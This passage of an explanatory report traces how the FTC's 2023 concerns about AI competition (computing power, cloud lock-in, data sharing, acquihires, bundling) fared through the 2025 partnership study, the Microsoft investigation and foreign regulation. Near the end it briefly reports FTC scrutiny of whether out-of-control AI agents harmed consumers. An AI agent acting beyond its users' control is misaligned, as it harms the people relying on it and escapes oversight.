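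The report raises many of the same concerns as the post about computing power and lock-in but doesn't cite the post. The overlap isn't surprising, since Jones, Nguyen and Ben Swartz worked on both. The report's conclusion quotes a *New York Times* essay, published eight weeks before the post, in which Khan argued that a handful of businesses controlled the raw materials of AI. When the FTC's Office of Technology explained how the study came about, it named the cloud inquiry and the Tech Summit but not the post, so it would be wrong to say that the post led to the study.

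### Data and inside information

In 2023, the staff's main worry about data was that companies with search engines and social networks had built up years of it. The study barely covers this, but it found data moving between partners. At least one cloud provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which it thought could speed up its work. A stronger model's answers can serve as worked examples for a weaker one, so the provider would benefit from its partner's expensive research without repeating it. In the other direction, at least one developer wanted training data from its cloud partner's products.

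Providers also received business information from their partners. At least one provider could see how many customers its partner's API had, and a provider received weekly revenue figures. One called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", because knowing what a leading developer would need helped it plan its chips and data centres. Another saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

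The 2023 post largely missed this risk. It treated a cloud provider's partner as a beneficiary that might get chips newcomers couldn't. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop models themselves, and a partner that shows one of them its methods and sales figures may be helping a future competitor. One company's documents mentioned the risk of a provider "cloning" its partner's research. In return, the developers got money, cheap computing and access to the providers' business customers, so they may have thought the exchange worthwhile. The report does not show whether they could have got the same help while revealing less.

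Providers can also learn about developers they have no stake in. All three sell access to many companies' models through their clouds, and Microsoft listed nearly 1,700 models in 2024. At least one provider tracked how often customers chose its own models over other companies' models and used the figures in business decisions.

### Lock-in

The evidence is strongest on lock-in, at least in the contracts. All three partnerships reportedly included spending commitments, and OpenAI had publicly named Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. More than one agreement restricted what a developer could do with other cloud companies. At least one effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud, or from keeping a substantially better version for its own customers. The staff had warned in 2023 that a large firm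 might protect its position through the terms of its own API, but in this case the cloud provider had obtained terms over the developer's API.

Moving to another cloud also takes technical work. Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Amazon's, and Amazon and Google offer their AI chips only through their own clouds. A developer that has adapted its programs to Amazon's or Google's chips must therefore rewrite some of that code if it leaves.

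The report's best-known example is weaker. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Staff inferred that the move was still under way 17 months later because a December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code was labeled "move to azure". The code belonged to GPT-2, an older model. The label suggests that some work remained, but it doesn't show how much or how urgently OpenAI was pursuing it, so it is a poor basis for estimating how long another developer would need to switch.

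Egress fees, the one form of lock-in that the 2023 post named, appear in the report only as something a developer might consider. Jones's commenters had complained about the fees, but the study did not measure their effect. Anthropic had agreements with two competing cloud providers at once, so its commitments did not confine it to one supplier, though they may have been expensive to escape.

### What the study could not decide

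The FTC staff acknowledged limits to their work. They used the word "market" in its everyday sense and did not define one for antitrust purposes. A court usually needs that definition, which identifies the competing products, before it can say how much power a company has. Staff had no evidence from start-ups, smaller cloud companies or customers, and wrote that they would need it to assess the effect on competition. They did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Because they had picked the three biggest partnerships, their findings may not apply to smaller ones.

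Several concerns from the 2023 post were therefore still open questions in January 2025. In a list of subjects for future work, the FTC's technologists asked how large datasets had affected developers without a cloud partner, how egress fees affected competition, and how providers might steer customers towards their own models.

All five commissioners voted to release the report, but they disagreed about its last substantive chapter, "Areas to Watch", where staff discussed how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publication because Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, objected to the chapter as speculation. Ferguson argued that a study of three partnerships, completed in less than a year, could not support broad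 conclusions, and that readers should skip the chapter "or read it with tremendous skepticism."

Ferguson was right that the staff could not predict the effects on competition from such a small study. But a reader who followed the advice to skip the chapter would miss some of the report's best evidence, including the provider's admission that it could not serve start-ups, the complaint about hoarding and the remark about cloning. Ferguson also took the underlying concern seriously. In the same statement, he called AI perhaps the greatest challenge yet to the big technology companies' dominance, and said the FTC should make sure those companies don't blunt that challenge by controlling AI developers.

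In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, which Ferguson joined, Holyoak (2025) also rejected the chapter but thought the study left "no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were important in shaping AI markets. She wanted the agency to consider in future whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers restrict what consumers can say or see.

FTC chair Khan drew a firmer conclusion in the agency's press release, saying the report showed how such deals can lock developers in, keep essential inputs from start-ups and expose confidential information. The contracts support the first claim, and the documents on revenue and model outputs support the last. The claim about start-ups goes beyond what staff had established. They had found a shortage and a possible motive for withholding supply, but had not connected the two.

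### The posts that disappeared

Ferguson later became chairman, and still had that title on the FTC's website in June 2026. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that the agency deleted more than 300 posts in March 2025, most of them published under Khan and critical of technology companies. It removed three more posts, on AI, in August and September. One was *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*. The other two concerned harm to consumers, and *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* (Bellan, 2025) dates them to October 2023 and January 2025. Common Dreams reported that the administration gave no explanation.

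A change of policy would not easily explain the loss of the open-weights post, because the White House's own AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models. Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025) quotes Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, saying in September that building on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups". The FTC's technologists had made much the same case a year earlier. The partnership report still quotes part of their post, about how people still disagreed over what "open" should mean for an AI model.

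The 2023 post on competition was not one of the three, and it was still on the FTC's website on 27 April 2026.

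## What markets and investigations have shown since 2023

### Computing power and open models

On the day the FTC staff published their post, the start-up Inflection AI announced that it had raised $1.3 billion to build its own models. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its employees. The leaders of Adept, another young developer, joined Amazon in June 2024. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of effort to raise money for base models. Both companies were well funded for start-ups and still gave up, which is consistent with the staff's argument about computing power.

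Other newcomers did better. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by late 2024 it had about 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in Memphis, though few founders can raise that kind of money. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, is harder to reconcile with the staff's view. In December 2024 it released the weights of V3, a model roughly as good as the leading American models of the time. Its technical report puts the final training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so building V3 from nothing would have cost more. Even so, $5.6 million is less than 1% of the $1 billion that Dario Amodei had given eight months earlier as the cost of models then in training.

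The staff had hoped that open models would keep up with closed ones, and they nearly have. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and still some months behind. A start-up that can accept that delay doesn't need to train its own base model, but it depends on others to keep funding new models and releasing them for free.

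Epoch AI also estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after. This is very good for businesses that use AI, but it does much less for a company that wants to build the best model, because the score it has to beat and the cost of training both keep rising. The staff's warning about computing power has held up at the frontier, where only a handful of companies can afford to compete, but looks too pessimistic for models slightly less capable than the best.

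Meta's change of course followed the order of the "open first, closed later" tactic that the post described, but mostly did not fit the rest of it. Meta released the weights of its Llama models for commercial use from July 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote a year later that selling access to models was not its business. In April 2026 it did not release the weights of Muse Spark, the first of its new Muse models. Developers could run Llama on their own machines without Meta collecting their data, and they could keep the versions they had downloaded or move to a Chinese model. Meta also made the change when it was behind its main rivals and had no captive customers. Businesses that had built on Llama did lose the upgrades they expected.

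### Looser ties to one cloud

The largest cloud providers have partly dropped egress fees, the staff's example of lock-in. Between January and March 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped charging customers to take their data out when they leave for good. A departing start-up with a petabyte of data could therefore save the full $50,000 in the earlier example. Customers who stay and regularly send data to a second provider may still pay. Competition may not be the only reason for the change, because the EU's Data Act, which phases out switching charges, came into force the day Google made its announcement.

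Exclusive arrangements between cloud companies and AI developers have also weakened. On 21 January 2025, four days after the FTC published its partnership report, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept only a right of first refusal, which let it supply the capacity before OpenAI looked elsewhere. Microsoft gave that up as well in October 2025, partly in return for OpenAI's agreement to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, about 18 times what Microsoft had reportedly invested by the time of the FTC's study. Under the October terms, Azure remained the only cloud where developers could get OpenAI's models through an API. A week later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

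Anthropic, which already used Amazon and Google, expanded its agreement with Google in October 2025 to as many as a million of Google's AI chips. The following month, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, at least six times what Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic (up to $5 billion). Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion.

These deals are evidence against the prediction that a developer would be stuck with its first cloud partner. But OpenAI and Anthropic could renegotiate because every provider wanted their business, and a start-up that rents a few hundred GPUs doesn't have that leverage. The new contracts also commit the developers to very large spending for years, so they can now choose between suppliers but still have little freedom to spend less.

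### Hiring a company without buying it

In April 2024 the FTC adopted a rule, proposed before the post, that would have banned nearly all non-compete clauses. The agency estimated that these clauses bound about 30 million workers. In August, two weeks before the rule was to take effect, federal judge Ada Brown in Texas set it aside, holding that Congress had not given the FTC power to make binding rules about unfair methods of competition. In September 2025 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the agency's appeal. Andrew Ferguson, by then chairman, had voted against the rule and preferred to challenge non-competes one company at a time. That month the agency took action against a pet cremation business that had imposed non-competes on nearly all its employees.

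The rule's failure has probably mattered less in AI than elsewhere, because so many AI engineers work in California. Large companies have had little trouble hiring people from start-ups. They increasingly use acquihires, in which they hire a start-up's key staff, and often license its technology, without buying the company. Meta's deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, was a variation in which Meta also took a large stake.

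| Deal | Date | Reported value | What the larger firm obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Two founders, most of the staff and a licence |
| Amazon–Adept | June 2024 | $330 million | The chief executive, other staff and a licence |
| Google–Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders, some researchers and a licence |
| Meta–Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | A 49% non-voting stake and the chief executive |
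| Nvidia–Groq | December 2025 | $20 billion | The founder, other leaders and a licence |

The argument that these deals evade merger review starts with the notification rules, which cover purchases of voting shares or assets. Hiring people doesn't count as either, a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't count as buying an asset, and non-voting shares are exempt. A firm can therefore take most of what made a start-up a competitor without the waiting period that a purchase would trigger. Section 7 of the Clayton Act can still apply to a deal that nobody had to notify, but the engineers have already moved by the time the FTC finds out about it.

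Nvidia's deal with Groq is the most worrying of the five. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, Groq designed chips that run trained models quickly, and the reported price was nearly three times investors' valuation of Groq three months earlier. A buyer might pay that much for excellent technology or to remove a threat, and we can't tell which from the price alone. Groq continued to operate and can license its designs to others because Nvidia's licence is not exclusive, but it would have to do so without the people who created them.

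Most acquihires arguably do little harm. Inflection and Adept were struggling to pay for training and might otherwise have failed slowly. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024 because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Engineers also benefit when they can take a better offer, as the FTC staff wanted them to be able to do. That makes it harder to object to acquihires, although losing a whole team is more likely to end a rival's business than losing one engineer.

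Scale AI sold data services to several of Meta's competitors, and Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with it after Meta bought its stake. They could find other suppliers, which limits the harm to them, but Scale lost important customers. In January 2026 Ferguson promised that the FTC would examine whether companies were using acquihires to avoid merger review. This matters because the post warned about acquisitions and non-competes but did not cover deals that need neither.

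### The Microsoft investigation

Of the concerns in the post, bundling comes closest to a live case. Feiner (2026), in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, reports that Google used the FTC's 2023 cloud inquiry to accuse Microsoft of using its dominance in other products to give its cloud an "unearned advantage". FTC staff then spent more than a year informally interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners. Late in 2024 they sent Microsoft a civil investigative demand, which Khan personally approved. Bloomberg's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) reported the investigation on 27 November. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had received the demand, and complained that it was "broad, wide ranging" and in places impossible to satisfy.

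In November 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 to authorise compulsory demands in investigations of AI products and services for ten years, so staff would not need a new resolution each time. It is unclear whether the Microsoft demand relied on that authority, since most of its questions were about ordinary software licences.

Bloomberg reporters saw a copy of the FTC's request for information from Microsoft. *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reports that the agency requested records going back to 2016, including what Microsoft spent to train models and obtain data. The agency also asked about Microsoft's data centres and the company's struggle to find enough computing power for customers. About a third of the questions concerned AI. One aim was to determine whether profits from Microsoft's other businesses gave it an edge over AI companies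 without such profits.

The FTC was also examining whether Microsoft had eliminated a potential competitor by cutting funding for its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. Microsoft had not notified regulators before the deal, and the agency wanted to know whether the companies had called it a partnership to avoid a merger investigation. The funding cuts have a plausible innocent explanation. According to Nylen and colleagues, Microsoft's earlier AI work was scattered across several divisions and was disappointing its chief executive. A company may abandon weak projects, so to show harm to competition, the FTC would need evidence that one of those projects might have become good enough to challenge OpenAI.

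Holmes reports in *Microsoft's AI Software Sales, OpenAI Deal Targeted by FTC Probe* that FTC officials put related questions to Microsoft's rivals. They asked about Microsoft's exclusive right to run OpenAI's models on its cloud and its share of OpenAI's revenue. They also asked how Microsoft sold Copilot, its AI assistant, and how it resold OpenAI's models to developers. The exclusivity question is less pressing now that OpenAI has other suppliers of computing power, although past conduct can still matter in a case.

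### Licences that favour Azure

The licensing complaint concerns terms that Microsoft changed in 2019. Customers say the change made its Windows software much more expensive to run on other companies' clouds. Suppose Azure charges $100 for a job and a rival charges $90, but using the rival adds $30 in Microsoft licence fees. The rival's total is then $120, so the customer will choose Azure despite the rival's lower price for computing. If the customer later buys AI services from the cloud where it already keeps its data, Microsoft gains that business too.

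In a survey covered in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026), US technology managers said they were choosing Azure mainly to avoid fees. Such surveys are weak evidence at best, because customers who dislike a price have reason to complain about it to a regulator.

ProPublica reported a more concrete example of a bundle. Starting in 2021, Microsoft gave US government agencies free upgrades to its advanced security products and sent consultants to install them. When the trial ended, the agencies began to pay. Former Microsoft sales leaders said they had known customers would be effectively locked in, and the offer took business from other security vendors and from cloud providers such as Amazon. Microsoft replied that the government had urgently asked for help against foreign hackers and that the company had designed the offer to avoid antitrust problems.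 Both accounts could be true, because a free product can be useful to customers and also lock them in.

Khan left soon after the demand went out, but the investigation continued under Ferguson. In early 2026 the FTC sent further demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The agency wanted evidence that Microsoft made Windows and Office harder to use on rival clouds. It also asked about Microsoft building AI, security and identity software (which controls who can log in) into those products. Microsoft has said that some features work differently on other clouds for technical reasons, and that a series of hacks has put pressure on it to include better security. It has also loosened some terms, particularly for small European cloud providers.

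Feiner obtained more details of the demands to rivals, which generally ran to more than 15 pages. The FTC asked what it costs to enter Microsoft's markets and what stands in the way. It also asked how companies compete for customers against a business that combines AI with a product like Microsoft 365, which includes Word and Excel. This is the problem in the example of the $12 assistant and the free $10 one, and the rivals' answers could replace the invented prices and costs with real ones. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, thought the agency was still at a fairly early stage and might see AI as part of an illegal tie or as an important competitive advantage.

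The stated purpose of the demands was to determine whether Microsoft had used unfair methods of competition, the same Section 5 language that appears in the post's heading. The staff in 2023 and the later investigators clearly shared some concerns. But ProPublica traces the investigation to the cloud inquiry, and the press accounts do not attribute it to the post.

By early December 2026 the FTC had announced no complaint against Microsoft. It might be cautious after losing its case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp in November 2025. The judge found that Meta did not currently hold a monopoly because it faced competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC is appealing. Microsoft can similarly argue that it faces competition in the cloud, and it told Feiner that Google's cloud business was growing 63% a year.

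### Faster movement abroad

In October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let it impose rules on how the company bundles products such as Excel, Teams and Copilot. About 20 million people in Britain use Microsoft's business software each month, and the CMA found that the difficulty of switching helps keep the company strong. The CMA was still assessing whether rivals can compete with Copilot, according to Reuters' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* (2026), so it has not found that the AI bundle excludes rivals. Microsoft disputes the proposal and says customers can use its products alongside competing services. The CMA will decide by February 2027.

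*UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a separate British investigation into whether Microsoft added Copilot to its 365 subscriptions, raised the price, and obscured a cheaper "Classic" plan without it. In the earlier example, the assistant was free at first and the price rose only after the rival had gone. Here the price rose when Copilot was added, so subscribers who had no use for it were immediately worse off unless they found the cheaper plan. That would be a consumer protection problem even if every rival assistant survived.

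Amazon and Microsoft may both become "gatekeepers" in the European Union, Hale (2026) reported on 4 December in *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Gatekeepers must follow special rules because so many businesses depend on them. Such rules would cover conduct that the FTC could stop only by winning a case.

### The FTC in late 2026

Ferguson has kept the agency interested in large technology companies, though he sometimes worries about different dangers than the 2023 staff did. In September 2026 Amodei called for an intentional slowdown in AI development because of safety concerns, and for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could coordinate it. Without an exemption, rivals that agreed to slow down might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation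 and an exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from newcomers.

Ferguson said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic. His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading developers to slow down could also protect their lead, but it doesn't address the safety argument. If the danger is real, a company that slows down alone may lose to one that doesn't, and an exemption would be meant to solve that problem.

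The FTC is also investigating AI developers for reasons largely unrelated to competition. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the inquiry concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. Deutscher (2026), in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, reports that its likely subjects include whether out-of-control AI agents had harmed consumers. The agency also planned to scrutinise METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

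The FTC's competition and consumer protection work are easy to confuse because both can rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and, separately, unfair or deceptive practices. The Microsoft investigation is based on the first ban. OpenAI could violate the second by misleading its users, no matter how many strong competitors it faced, so the October demands are not evidence that the FTC has taken up the 2023 post's concerns.

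Whether the FTC pursues those concerns now depends more on the president, because of the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, explains that a president could previously remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When the Court decided the case six to three, the Commission had two members, both Republicans. Feiner pointed out that they could end the Microsoft investigation with no commissioner from the other party to object or tell the public.
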